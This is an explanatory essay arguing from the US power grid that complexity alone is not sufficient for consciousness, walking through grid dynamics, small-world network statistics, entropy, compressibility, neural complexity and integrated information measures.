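# Why the US power grid is not considered conscious: complexity and organisation as criteria of consciousness

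## The power grid and the argument that complexity is not enough

The US power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers, loads and control systems that supplies electricity to almost everyone in the country. It spans a continent, its parts constantly affect one another, and it corrects many of its own disturbances, yet almost nobody thinks it has experiences. This makes it a useful test case for the popular idea that any system becomes conscious once it is complex enough. If that idea were right, the grid should be a strong candidate for consciousness, so anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt the idea.

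Human brains are also complex, and they are conscious. If complexity alone doesn't explain the difference between a brain and a power grid, the explanation may lie in organisation, meaning which parts of a system affect which others, how and when. Theories of consciousness disagree about what kind of organisation matters, and some deny that organisation is all that matters.

### Consciousness, intelligence and responsiveness

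Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a toothache is conscious in this sense, and a dentist's drill presumably is not. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a paper on whether language models could be conscious, explains it as a capacity for subjective experience.

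*Consciousness in the Brain* (Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet, 2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of the mind, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, decisions, action and speech. The question about the grid concerns phenomenal consciousness. Plenty of information about the network is available for decisions in its control rooms, but this does not settle whether the network feels anything.

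Intelligence is distinct from consciousness. Feeling a toothache doesn't require intelligence, and a program can play excellent chess without anyone supposing that it enjoys winning. Seth makes the same distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He accepts that AI systems are growing more capable but disputes that computation is sufficient for consciousness.

A system can also respond to its surroundings without being conscious, as a thermostat responds to temperature. Consciousness can also continue without responses. The neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the example of dreaming in Scientific American's *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness* (2009). During REM sleep, a central paralysis stops the sleeper from acting, but the experiences continue. Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, add locked-in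 syndrome, in which a patient is almost completely paralysed while consciousness and thought stay largely intact. Doctors can find the condition very hard to diagnose because they look for responses. A grid responds to disturbances many times a day, but these responses alone are not evidence of experience, and a lack of response would not prove that experience was absent.

### How the grid works

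The contiguous United States has three grids, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. Within each, the generators run in step at about 60 hertz (cycles per second). The three do not run in step with one another, and only limited ties join them. According to a University of Washington primer, the links around Texas are thin largely because of a wish to avoid federal oversight, and the Western network includes two Canadian balancing authorities and one Mexican one. "The US power grid" is therefore partly a political label, since the physical units are the interconnections and their edges don't follow the national border.

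The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts the total capacity of plants of at least one megawatt at 1,280,799 megawatts at the end of 2025. Those plants generated about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours during the year, an average of roughly 506,000 megawatts, or about 40% of capacity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2023) had earlier counted 25,378 generators at about 12,538 plants.

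Figures for the wires vary more. NREL, a federal energy laboratory, gives over 642,000 miles of high-voltage lines, 6.3 million miles of local distribution lines and 145 million customers. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) gives nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage lines. The gap is too wide for new construction to explain, and the two sources most likely use different thresholds for "high voltage".

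In a conventional plant, steam, water or burning gas pushes a turbine, and the turbine spins a heavy magnet, the rotor, inside coils of wire. All the rotors in one interconnection keep the same electrical rhythm. They keep it because each one pushes and pulls on the others through the power lines. Engineers describe a single generator with what they call the swing equation. In a simplified form, which ignores losses in the lines and holds voltages constant, it reads:

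$$M_i \frac{d^2\delta_i}{dt^2} + D_i \frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = P_i - \sum_j K_{ij}\,\sin(\delta_i - \delta_j)$$

The subscript $i$ labels a generator, $j$ runs over the generators it exchanges power with, and $t$ is time. The other symbols are as follows.

- $\delta_i$ is the rotor's angle: how far it has run ahead of, or fallen behind, an imaginary reference that turns at exactly 60 hertz.
- $d\delta_i/dt$ is the rate at which that angle changes, so it is zero when the generator runs at exactly 60 hertz. $d^2\delta_i/dt^2$ is the rotor's acceleration.
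- $M_i$ is inertia. A heavy rotor has a large $M_i$, and its speed changes slowly.
- $D_i$ is damping, the combined effect of everything that resists a departure from 60 hertz.
- $P_i$ is the power that the turbine puts in, less the power that customers close to the generator draw.
- $K_{ij}$ is the most power that can flow between generators $i$ and $j$. It grows with the voltage at each end and with the strength of the connection.

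The sum on the right is the power that generator $i$ sends to its neighbours. This exchange of power links the separate machines into a system. If the connection between two generators can carry at most 1,000 megawatts and one leads the other by 30 degrees, the leading generator sends 1,000 × sin 30°, or 500 megawatts. If a disturbance pushes the lead to 40 degrees, the flow rises to about 643 megawatts. The extra 143 megawatts slow the leading machine and speed up the lagging one, as a spring between them would.

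It behaves like a spring only up to a point, though. Past 90 degrees the sine starts to fall, so a machine that pulls further ahead sends less power, loses its brake and pulls ahead faster still. It drops out of step, protective equipment disconnects it, and the remaining machines have to carry what it carried. (Solar panels and batteries have no rotor. They connect through electronics with control rules of their own, and the equation above doesn't describe them.)

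On top of this physical coupling sits a layer of automatic control. Suppose a large plant fails. The other generators make up the missing power at once, and the energy comes out of their spinning rotors, which slow down. The frequency across the interconnection starts to fall. Each participating generator has a governor, a device that adjusts how much steam, water or gas reaches the turbine, and the governor reacts to the fall according to a setting known as droop. The usual setting is 5%, which means that a 5% drop in frequency would move the output by 100% of the machine's capacity. For smaller changes the response is proportional:

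$$\frac{\Delta P}{P_{\max}} = -\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{f_0}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the change in output, $P_{\max}$ the generator's capacity, $R$ the droop (0.05), $\Delta f$ the change in frequency and $f_0$ the normal 60 hertz. A fall of 0.03 hertz is 0.05% of 60. Dividing this by the 5% droop gives 1%, so a 500-megawatt generator adds 5 megawatts. A hundred such generators add 500 megawatts. They don't need to communicate with each other, because they all respond to the same frequency. The added power stops the fall, and a smaller fall produces a smaller correction. This calculation assumes a governor without a dead zone. Many real governors ignore deviations of less than a few hundredths of a hertz, so they might not respond to a fall of 0.03 hertz.

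Droop stops the frequency from falling further but leaves it slightly below 60 hertz. The balancing authorities, which match supply to demand in their own areas, then restore it. Brown University's *Understanding the US Electric Grid* (2026) stresses that people still do much of this work, with staff running the control rooms by hand around the clock.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on* (2017), Seth Blumsack, a specialist in energy systems, compares the grid's tightly connected elements to gears in a machine. When one becomes a little unstable, the others can compensate, but they can also over-compensate, become unstable themselves and bring the system down. On August 14, 2003, a power line in rural Ohio touched a tree limb. A plant went offline, then another, and the shifting loads set off a chain reaction that shut down about 100 plants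 and affected more than 55 million people. In a Western blackout of the 1990s, one piece of equipment failed in Wyoming and overloaded two others nearby, and the next failure was almost 800 miles away, on the border of Oregon and Idaho. Blumsack says that no existing theory predicts or explains such patterns. The grid is complex in any ordinary sense of the word, because its behaviour as a whole still surprises engineers who understand well the laws each device follows.

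### The argument

1. If complexity were sufficient for consciousness, the power grid would be conscious.
2. The power grid is not conscious.
3. Therefore complexity is not sufficient for consciousness.

The argument is valid, since a claim that implies something false must itself be false, so any dispute must be about the premises. The first premise assumes that the grid is at least as complex as a system needs to be for consciousness. Someone who believes that consciousness appears above a certain level of complexity can reply that the grid falls below that level.

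Nobody has established by measurement that the grid is not conscious. One reason to think it isn't is that engineers can explain what it does in terms of rotor angles, governor settings and operators' decisions, without mentioning experience. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a complete physical account of a brain might not mention experience either, and brains are conscious. The premise rests mostly on a judgement that nearly everyone shares. Koch warns about such judgements, noting that people have strong feelings about which things are conscious, shaped by tradition, religion and law, but no step-by-step procedure for checking them. In practice, then, whether people accept the argument depends on whether they find it more credible that the grid feels nothing or that complexity is enough for consciousness, and most will be far surer that the grid feels nothing.

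The argument is about whether the grid as a whole is conscious. Blumsack calls the grid an integrated human-technological system, and on that description the conscious people in its control rooms are part of it. But a football crowd also contains thousands of conscious people, and people don't usually suppose that the crowd has an experience of its own in addition to theirs.

The argument refutes only the claim that complexity is sufficient for consciousness, using the grid as an example of something complex that isn't conscious. Complexity could still be necessary for consciousness, just as oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire even though a room full of oxygen isn't on fire. To show that complexity isn't necessary, one would need an example of something simple that is conscious, rather than a complex system like the grid.

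Several writers claim that complexity is necessary for consciousness without claiming that it is sufficient. *Brain basis of self*, a paper on dreaming, reports the view of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman that consciousness requires a certain degree of complexity, with parts less independent than the molecules of a gas but less ordered than those of a crystal. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* calls some complexity a likely necessary condition but "not a decisive one". All of these writers can accept the grid argument without changing their views.

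### Who thinks complexity is enough?

The argument is directed at the view that complexity alone is enough for consciousness, which few researchers hold without qualification. They usually hold a more careful view that they, or the headline writers covering their work, describe in terms of complexity.

Koch's 2009 essay, for example, introduces Tononi's integrated information theory under a subtitle about whether complexity is "the secret to sentience". According to the theory, a conscious system must have a large repertoire of different possible states and must be integrated, so that it can't be divided without loss. Koch uses his laptop to illustrate the second requirement, which no amount of stored information can meet by itself. The laptop's 60-gigabyte disk can hold more than his lifetime of memories, but the files aren't connected to one another. Nothing in the machine links a photograph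 of a toddler to a later one of the same girl as a teenager, whereas his own memories are heavily cross-linked.

Elsewhere in the essay, Koch's wording is looser. He writes that computers, or the billions of them on the Internet, will have a nonzero amount of integrated information if the causal relations among their parts are "complex enough". He also accepts, as an unavoidable consequence of the theory, that every sufficiently integrated and differentiated system has some minimal consciousness. This makes the combination of sufficient integration and differentiation enough for consciousness, but leaves open whether the grid has that combination.

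The looser wording spread. An essay on Science 2.0 discusses an interview in which Koch told *Slate* that the Internet is a very complex system and could in principle be conscious. His argument started from the number of transistors in the world's computers, some 10¹⁸, which is about a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain. The essay objects that if complexity were enough, ecosystems should be conscious too. This is the grid argument with a different example, and the essay reaches the same conclusion, that only a "particular type of complexity" could produce consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *Slate* also interviewed, thought the Internet had the right sort of connectivity to support a mind, but judged it extremely unlikely to be conscious because its architecture is so different from a brain's.

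In his more technical writing, Koch emphasises organisation. He and Tononi, in *Consciousness* (2014), describe how one might rearrange the Internet to score highly under their theory. Each computer would send a signal when it was on, and the signals it received would raise or lower its own chance of being on. They add that the Internet doesn't currently work this way. The rearrangement would change only how the computers influence one another, not how many there are.

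*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a view closer to the one the argument targets. The model estimates how far the available evidence supports consciousness in a given system according to thirteen "stances", some of them scientific theories and some informal attitudes. One stance, cognitive complexity, holds that consciousness arises in systems whose internal processing is rich and interrelated enough, but does not specify a particular set of mental functions. The paper does not endorse this stance. It lists representative papers for most of the thirteen but none for this one, which suggests that cognitive complexity is a widespread assumption more than a worked-out theory.

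Under this stance, the model sets the odds at about 50 to 1 that a non-conscious system lacks complexity. Finding complexity therefore counts as very strong evidence of consciousness, since it is about 45 times likelier in a conscious system than in a non-conscious one. Shiller and colleagues start every system at a one in six probability of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5.

The paper does not score a power grid, so the figures here are inferred from its stance. It defines complexity in terms of many interconnected components working together in sophisticated ways, and the grid seems to qualify. If complexity is counted as definitely present, it alone would raise the odds that the grid is conscious from 1:5 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. Intelligence, language and internal representations also count under this stance. If the grid lacks all three, the model's conversion rules bring the figure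 down to roughly even odds, which is still far higher than almost anyone would accept. These figures depend on the assumption that complexity is rare among things that aren't conscious. If power grids, ecosystems and economies all have it, then it is fairly common among such things, and finding it in a new system should be much weaker evidence of consciousness.

The choice matters for the systems that the model does score. Under the cognitive complexity stance, the median probability of consciousness for 2024 language models was 0.57, the highest any of the thirteen stances gave them and above the figure for chickens. With all stances weighted equally, the figure for the language models was 0.08. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the absolute values seriously, because the starting probability of one in six is largely arbitrary. The comparison between stances is more informative,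 and it shows how much the results can depend on treating complexity as a sign of consciousness.

### Evidence from people

Schleisman and Levin challenge the link between complexity and consciousness more directly, calling the evidence for it tenuous. They look only at humans, whom they assume to be conscious, and ask whether consciousness varies with the complexity of the brain or of its input. This lets them avoid deciding which animals or machines are conscious.

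Schleisman and Levin conclude that consciousness is at least partly independent of cognitive complexity. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through signs on her palm and wrote eloquently about a rich inner life. A woman known in the research literature as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, which most people rely on for language, yet she finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Colour-blind people take in less visual information than others, but nobody thinks they are less conscious.

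The cases are evidence against the idea that consciousness increases and decreases with complexity. They are much weaker evidence against the idea of a threshold. Keller had lost two senses but still had a brain, and EG's remaining cortex was still enormously intricate, so a defender of the threshold can say that every person on the list is far above it. The grid argument is stronger against the threshold claim because the grid is complex and most people think it is plainly not conscious.

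Schleisman and Levin also complain that researchers lack a good definition of complexity in the relevant sense. They reject one common definition, which equates complexity with incompressibility, meaning that a thing can't be described briefly. They find it more promising to look for systems organised on many scales with specific causal structures, so their criticism does not rule out a role for the right kind of complexity.

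The best evidence against the argument that complexity is not enough comes from brain recordings. *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of about twenty years of work, finds that measures of brain complexity are higher when consciousness is present and lower when it is lost, even in difficult cases such as dreaming and severe brain injury. In this literature, "complexity" means only the joint presence of integration and differentiation.

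Michele Farisco, writing on The Ethics Blog in 2021, points out that a correlation between complex activity and consciousness in healthy people doesn't show that complexity is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. He hesitates to extend the correlation even to patients with disorders of consciousness. Extending it to a power grid is a much larger step, because the studies compare brains only with other brains, which all have living cells, dense two-way wiring and a body to regulate. Among cars on a road in the same gear, engine speed is an excellent guide to how fast a car is moving, but an engine on a test bench can turn just as fast without moving a car, which also needs a gearbox and wheels. Complexity might likewise track consciousness very well inside a brain but be no guide to it in a system that lacks whatever else brains supply.

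### Three replies

A defender of complexity has three ways to answer the grid argument.

One reply is that the grid is not complex enough. It has about 25,000 generators, far fewer than the 20 billion neurons that Koch gives for the human cortex, and it may be simpler than it looks in other respects. But this reply is ad hoc unless it includes a measure of complexity and a threshold chosen for reasons other than excluding the grid.

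Another reply is to accept that the grid is conscious, perhaps very faintly. Common sense has been wrong before, and there is no test that could show either that the grid is conscious or that it isn't. But this reply gives up one of the few judgements about consciousness on which almost everyone agrees. Some people think this is enough to refute a theory, and one published objection to integrated information theory is that it implies that power grids are conscious.

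The remaining reply is that complexity in general is not enough for consciousness, but complexity organised in a particular way is. Most of the researchers above, including Koch and Tononi, already hold a version of this view. Its defenders need to identify a kind of organisation that brains have and the grid lacks. They also need a reason to connect that organisation with experience, beyond the fact that doing so gives the right answer about both.

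The rest of the text tests these replies, starting with whether the grid is complex enough, which depends on how one measures complexity.

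## How complexity is measured, and how the grid compares with a nervous system

Brain researchers use "complexity" for several different quantities. *Consciousness and complexity* draws on 182 studies found by searching for "entropy", "fractal", "mutual information" and "criticality" as well as "complexity". A system can have a great deal of one of these properties and none of another.

Most measures of complexity don't depend on integrated information theory, although much of the literature treats complexity as little more than another name for it. *How much consciousness is there in complexity?* objects to this because critics who reject the theory then tend to dismiss the measures too. Each measure is a number calculated from certain facts about a system, so one can check directly whether it distinguishes a brain from a power grid. Network scientists have calculated one of them, small-world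 structure, for a real grid. How the others apply to the grid is an inference from their definitions.

### Parts and links

The simplest measure is a count of parts. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has roughly 300 neurons. If each generator counts as one part, the grid has over 80 times as many parts as the worm's nervous system and about a millionth as many as the human cortex.

These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a part. The grid has 145 million parts if each customer is one. If each transistor in its electronic meters and control computers is a part, the grid almost certainly has more parts than the cortex has neurons. A teaspoon of water contains more than 10²³ molecules, far more parts than the grid has by either count. Counting parts gives no reason to prefer one choice of part over another, and it leaves out how the parts affect each other.

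Counting the links between parts captures a little of what is missing. *Brain basis of self* gives an average of 1,000 connections per neuron in the human brain, whereas a typical junction in the high-voltage grid has two or three lines. The difference is large, but a link count depends on what counts as a link. Every grain in a heap of sand attracts every other grain by gravity, so if gravitational attraction counts, every pair of grains is linked. A stricter rule would count only links that make some difference to what the parts do, but applying it requires looking at more than the number of links.

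### Small-world structure

*Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (Watts and Strogatz, 1998) describes the pattern of links in a network with two quantities. The path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes. In a network of friends, it is the share of pairs of a person's friends who know each other, averaged over everybody.

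Their model starts with a ring of nodes, each linked to its nearest neighbours on either side. It then moves one end of each link, with a fixed probability, to a node chosen at random. The ring stays regular if the probability is zero and becomes a completely random network if it is one. In a regular ring of 1,000 nodes with 10 links each, the shortest route between two nodes averages about 50 steps, and about two-thirds of the possible links among a node's neighbours exist. In a random network of the same size, the route averages about 3 steps, but only about 1% of the possible links among a node's neighbours exist.

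Between these extremes is a wide range of networks with paths almost as short as in a random network and clustering almost as high as on the regular ring. Watts and Strogatz call these networks small worlds. Moving a few links is enough to shorten the paths this much, because each shortcut shortens the path between the two nodes it joins, between their neighbours, and between their neighbours' neighbours. The clustering stays high because moving one link out of a tight cluster barely changes it.

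They then looked for the same combination in real networks, including the power grid of the western United States and the nervous system of *C. elegans*. In the grid, the nodes are generators, transformers and substations, and the links are the high-voltage lines between them. In the worm, the nodes are neurons, and two neurons are linked if a synapse or a gap junction (a direct electrical contact) connects them. They compared each network with random networks that had the same number of nodes and average number of links per node.

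| | Western US power grid | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4,941 | 282 |
| Average links per node | 2.67 | 14 |
| Path length | 18.7 | 2.65 |
| Path length in a random network | 12.4 | 2.25 |
| Clustering | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| Clustering in a random network | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Both networks are small worlds by this standard, with paths not much longer than random ones and clustering several times higher. (The random clustering figure for the grid looks like a slip. Watts and Strogatz's own approximation, links per node divided by number of nodes, gives about 0.0005. The smaller figure would make the grid's clustering stand out even more.)

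The resemblance is fairly loose, though. On average, a signal could get from one neuron in the worm to another in fewer than three steps, while getting from one node of the grid to another takes nearly 19. The model also assumes that the number of links per node is much larger than the natural logarithm of the number of nodes. For the grid this logarithm is 8.5, well above its 2.67 links per node.

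If the grid isn't conscious, small-world structure is not sufficient for consciousness. The same conclusion follows from a network of 225,226 film actors in which Watts and Strogatz found small-world structure. Two actors are linked if they appeared in a film together, so the network is only a record of past collaborations and doesn't do anything. Watts and Strogatz expected many large, sparse networks to have this structure, so finding it in a brain does little to distinguish the brain from other things. Their result leaves open whether consciousness requires small-world structure along with something else.

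Watts and Strogatz's comparison also doesn't show that a grid and a nervous system work alike. They treated all nodes as identical and all links as equal and two-way, which they called "crude approximations". This leaves out the direction in which a worm's synapse transmits and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, as well as how much power a line in the grid can carry and whether a node generates electricity or only passes it on. In the Western blackout that began in Wyoming, the next failure was almost 800 miles away, and nobody could have predicted it from the map of links alone.

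Watts and Strogatz simulated different processes on small-world networks. Disease spread much more easily than on a regular lattice. When the nodes followed a simple majority rule, the network could identify which of two states was more common at the start, and did so better than any rule then known could on a regular ring. Nodes that oscillate, as generators do, synchronised almost as readily as if each were linked to all the others. The same wiring can support all of these processes, so it does not determine which of them a network carries out, let alone whether the network has experiences.

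### Entropy and compressibility

A wiring diagram stays the same whether the system is busy or switched off. Entropy is a measure of the activity itself, and specifically of how unpredictable it is. If a system $X$ is in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four separate coins have 16 equally likely states and an entropy of 4 bits. If someone glues the four coins together so that they always land the same way up, only two states remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit.

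If each of the grid's 25,378 generators is recorded as on or off, the entropy cannot exceed 25,378 bits. It would reach that figure only if every generator were on half the time, independently of the others. The true value must be much lower, since nuclear plants run nearly all the time and solar plants all stop at night. The figure also depends on how finely one measures, even if the grid itself stays the same. Reading the frequency to the nearest thousandth of a hertz instead of the nearest hundredth adds up to 3.3 bits to each reading.

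The more serious problem is that entropy is highest when the parts are independent of each other. A crowd of people tossing coins has more entropy than any machine with the same number of two-state parts, because the machine's parts constrain one another. The textbook chapter *Information Theory of Complex Systems* presents entropy as a starting point for measures of complexity, which seems right because entropy alone measures disorder.

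Lempel-Ziv complexity starts from a recording instead of a list of probabilities. One turns the recording into a string of zeros and ones, for example by writing 1 whenever the signal is above its average. One then reads the string from left to right and cuts it into blocks, each the shortest run of digits that has not occurred earlier in the string. An earlier occurrence counts even if it overlaps the block. The score is the number of blocks.

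- Sixteen zeros make 2 blocks: a single 0, and then a run that only repeats it.
- The alternating string 0101010101010101 makes 3 blocks: 0, then 1, then the rest.
- The irregular string 0001101001000101 makes 6 blocks: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. (The last block has occurred before, but the string ends there.)

An irregular signal therefore scores higher than a repetitive one. *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* lists this measure among those that researchers have tried on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to compare waking people with people under the anaesthetic propofol. The perturbational complexity index, also on the list, uses a similar compression of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse.

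For the grid, the result depends on which signal one records. The voltage at a wall socket is an almost perfect 60-hertz wave, so it compresses well. The small drifts in frequency around 60 hertz are irregular and compress badly. Static from an untuned radio would probably compress even less. Like entropy, this measure can't distinguish one rich system from a collection of unrelated ones. A hundred people tossing coins in a hundred cities produce a record that hardly compresses, but nobody would call them a single complex system.

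### Energy flow per unit of mass

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. It can be calculated without probabilities or signals. His figures come to about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 2 for the human body, 15 for the human brain and 50 for modern society. He offers the measure as a common scale for complexity across the history of the universe, from galaxies to civilisations, and not as a test for consciousness.

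Anyone who used power per kilogram as a test of consciousness would have to explain why society, at 50 watts per kilogram, isn't more conscious than a brain. Household appliances would be even harder to explain. A two-kilowatt kettle holding a litre of water weighs perhaps two kilograms, so it uses about 1,000 watts per kilogram, more than 60 times the figure for the brain.

The grid's power per kilogram depends on which parts are counted. At its average output of about 506,000 megawatts, the grid would match the brain's 15 watts per kilogram if it weighed about 34 million tonnes. The turbines and generators alone weigh less than this, so counting only them would put the grid above the brain. But hydroelectric dams are arguably part of the grid too, and the concrete in the Grand Coulee Dam alone weighs roughly 20 million tonnes. Including the dams, boilers, towers and poles would put the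 grid below the brain. Chaisson's figure for society also depends on what is counted, since he divides the world's energy use by the mass of its people and leaves out their buildings and machines. Power per kilogram also doesn't measure what the energy does inside the system.

### Neural complexity

In *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman designed a measure for the combination that entropy leaves out. They started from the fact that local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates differ in anatomy and function, yet the whole brain acts together in perception and behaviour. The measure was meant to be high only when a system has both properties, so that small groups of units behave fairly independently while large groups are far from independent.

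Their measure, neural complexity, relies on mutual information. For two groups of units $A$ and $B$, this is:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

where $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the two groups taken together. Mutual information is the number of bits that the state of one group reveals about the state of the other. It is zero if they are unrelated.

To find the neural complexity of a system of $n$ units, one takes every subset of a given size $k$, works out the mutual information between that subset and the rest of the system, and averages the results. One does this for each size up to half the system and adds up the averages:

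$$C_N(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \big\langle I(X^k_j;\, X - X^k_j) \big\rangle_j$$

Here $X^k_j$ is the $j$-th subset of size $k$, $X - X^k_j$ is the rest of the system, and the angle brackets denote the average over all subsets of that size. The sum stops at half the number of units because larger subsets would repeat divisions already counted.

Four units, A, B, C and D, are enough to show how this works. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

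**All independent.** No subset reveals anything about the rest, so every term is zero and the neural complexity is 0 bits.

When the four units are locked together, they are always in the same state. Any subset, the remaining units and the whole system each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information between a subset and the rest is always 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The average is 1 bit for single units and 1 bit for pairs, and the neural complexity is their sum, 2 bits.

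In **two separate locked pairs**, A always matches B and C always matches D, but the pairs are independent of each other. The whole has an entropy of 2 bits. A single unit shares 1 bit with the rest, because its state determines its partner's. Of the six subsets of two units, AB and CD share nothing with the rest. The other four, such as AC, share 2 bits, because they contain one unit from each pair and so determine the state of the rest. The average is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6, or 4/3. Adding the 1 bit for single units gives 7/3, or about 2.33 bits.

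The separate pairs have the highest score of these systems, although they fall into two halves with no connection between them. Their lead grows with the size of the system. A hundred units locked together score 50 bits, while the same units in 50 unrelated pairs score about 854. Most subsets split many pairs, and each split pair adds a bit to the mutual information. The few divisions that split no pairs have almost no effect on the average.

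### Looking for the weakest division

Using the lowest mutual information across all ways of dividing the system in two, instead of the average, can reveal such a gap. For the separate pairs, the division between AB and CD gives 0 bits, so the score drops to 0. For the locked system, every division gives 1 bit, so the score is 1. The locked system now scores higher, whereas the separate pairs had the higher average. An average over many divisions can hide the fact that a system consists of unconnected parts.

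Another arrangement of four units shows that the minimum has a weakness too. A and B are independent, C copies A, and D is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. The units play different roles, but no division separates them into unrelated groups.

| Four-unit system | Entropy | Neural complexity | Lowest mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All locked together | 1 | 2 | 1 |
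| Two separate pairs | 2 | 7/3 | 0 |
| Connected, with different roles | 2 | 8/3 | 1 |

The mixed system has a higher neural complexity than the separate pairs, so neural complexity doesn't always favour systems that split into independent parts. But the minimum is the same for the mixed system as for the locked one, because one possible division cuts off a single two-state unit, which can't share more than 1 bit with the rest. The minimum detects a lack of unity well but detects variety poorly, so a measure meant to capture both unity and variety would need to combine elements of the minimum and neural complexity.

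The US grid resembles the separate pairs. The generators in one interconnection share a frequency, so a reading in Florida is a good guide to the frequency in Ohio but a very poor guide to the frequency in California, which belongs to a different interconnection. A random subset of American generators would include some from each interconnection and would share a lot of information with the rest, so the grid's neural complexity could be high. But if the grid is divided along the boundary between the Eastern and Western interconnections, the frequencies in the two parts share almost no information. Anyone asking whether the grid is a single complex system should therefore consider each interconnection separately.

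Even the minimum can mislead, because mutual information measures correlation, not influence. Demand rises on weekday mornings in both the East and the West, so their power outputs are correlated even though neither drives the other. For this reason, *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) bases the quantity Φ on how a system's parts affect one another.

### The dynamic core

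In a 1998 paper in *Science*, Tononi and Edelman made neural complexity part of a theory of consciousness called the dynamic core hypothesis. It starts from two features of experience. Each experience is unified, so a person cannot, for instance, see the left half of a scene as one experience and the right half as another. Each experience is also one of an enormous number that the person could have had. Tononi and Edelman inferred that the activity behind consciousness must be both integrated and differentiated.

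Tononi and Edelman proposed that a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only while it belongs to a functional cluster, whose members interact, over a fraction of a second, much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. To find a cluster, they divided the integration within a group by the mutual information between that group and everything outside it. Integration here is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole.

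In the system of two separate pairs, the pair AB has an integration of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit and shares 0 bits with the rest, so the ratio of integration to shared information has no upper limit. Each pair is a separate cluster, but the four units together are not a cluster. Identifying clusters before measuring their complexity guards against the problem with averages.

The cluster must also be highly differentiated, with high neural complexity. Tononi and Edelman placed it mainly in the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They called the cluster a "dynamic" core because the set of neurons in it changes from moment to moment, so the core is a process and not a fixed region of the brain.

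Neither a gas nor a crystal could be such a core. The molecules in a gas move almost independently, so the state of one carries almost no information about the others. Like the four independent units, a gas has high entropy but no functional cluster. In a crystal, the atoms hold each other in place, so the whole has very few possible states. Since two groups of atoms can't share more information than either contains, their mutual information is also close to zero.

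The grid's generators share a frequency, but their outputs differ and change through the day, so the grid is unlike both a gas and a crystal. Supply must match demand at every moment, so when one group of plants produces less, others have to produce more. On the face of it, each interconnection could be a functional cluster. Its differentiation is harder to judge, because operators and governors keep the frequency very uniform, near 60 hertz, but power flows along individual lines vary a great deal.

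The need for a balance between order and disorder therefore doesn't exclude the grid. The rest of Tononi and Edelman's hypothesis might, because it concerns rapid two-way signalling in a particular part of the brain. They did not propose that every cluster, whatever its material, would be conscious if it reached a certain score.

### Can one number capture it?

Edelman later became more cautious about such scores. In *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006), he and his co-authors, including Seth and Izhikevich, examined neural complexity, Φ and a measure called causal density. They concluded that the complexity of the systems underlying consciousness varies across space, time and levels of organisation, and that no single measure fully captures it. They recommended using several measures together, and expected that some aspects of consciousness could not be measured at all.

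Causal density is the share of possible influences between units that are actually present. The measure defines influence statistically: one unit influences another if the pasts of both units predict the second unit's future better than the second unit's past alone. Four units have 12 possible one-way influences. If A and B influence each other, C and D influence each other, and there are no other influences, the causal density is 4/12, or one third. Unlike neural complexity, causal density includes the direction of influence, but it counts weak and strong influences equally and ignores the size of the system. Two units that influence each other therefore have the highest possible causal density, 1, which is at least as high as any brain's.

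Seth and colleagues showed that Φ can depend on the variables used to describe a network. They described a simple network in which one neuron's output outweighs all the others combined, so every neuron settles into the same state within two time steps. By the definition of Φ then in use, a network of $n$ such neurons scores $n$ bits, even though it does almost nothing. When Seth and colleagues rewrote the equations to track only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, the network behaved exactly as before, but Φ could no longer exceed 2 bits, however large the network was.

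They found a related problem with oscillators. Under the same definition, two oscillators locked in step have an infinite Φ if their timing is treated as a continuous quantity, because such a quantity has infinitely many possible values. An alternative formula avoids the infinity, but its result depends on the unit of time and can be negative. A calculation for the grid would face the same difficulty, because the grid consists largely of generators turning in step, which engineers describe with continuous angles. The calculation would first require choosing how finely to measure the angles, and that choice could determine the result.

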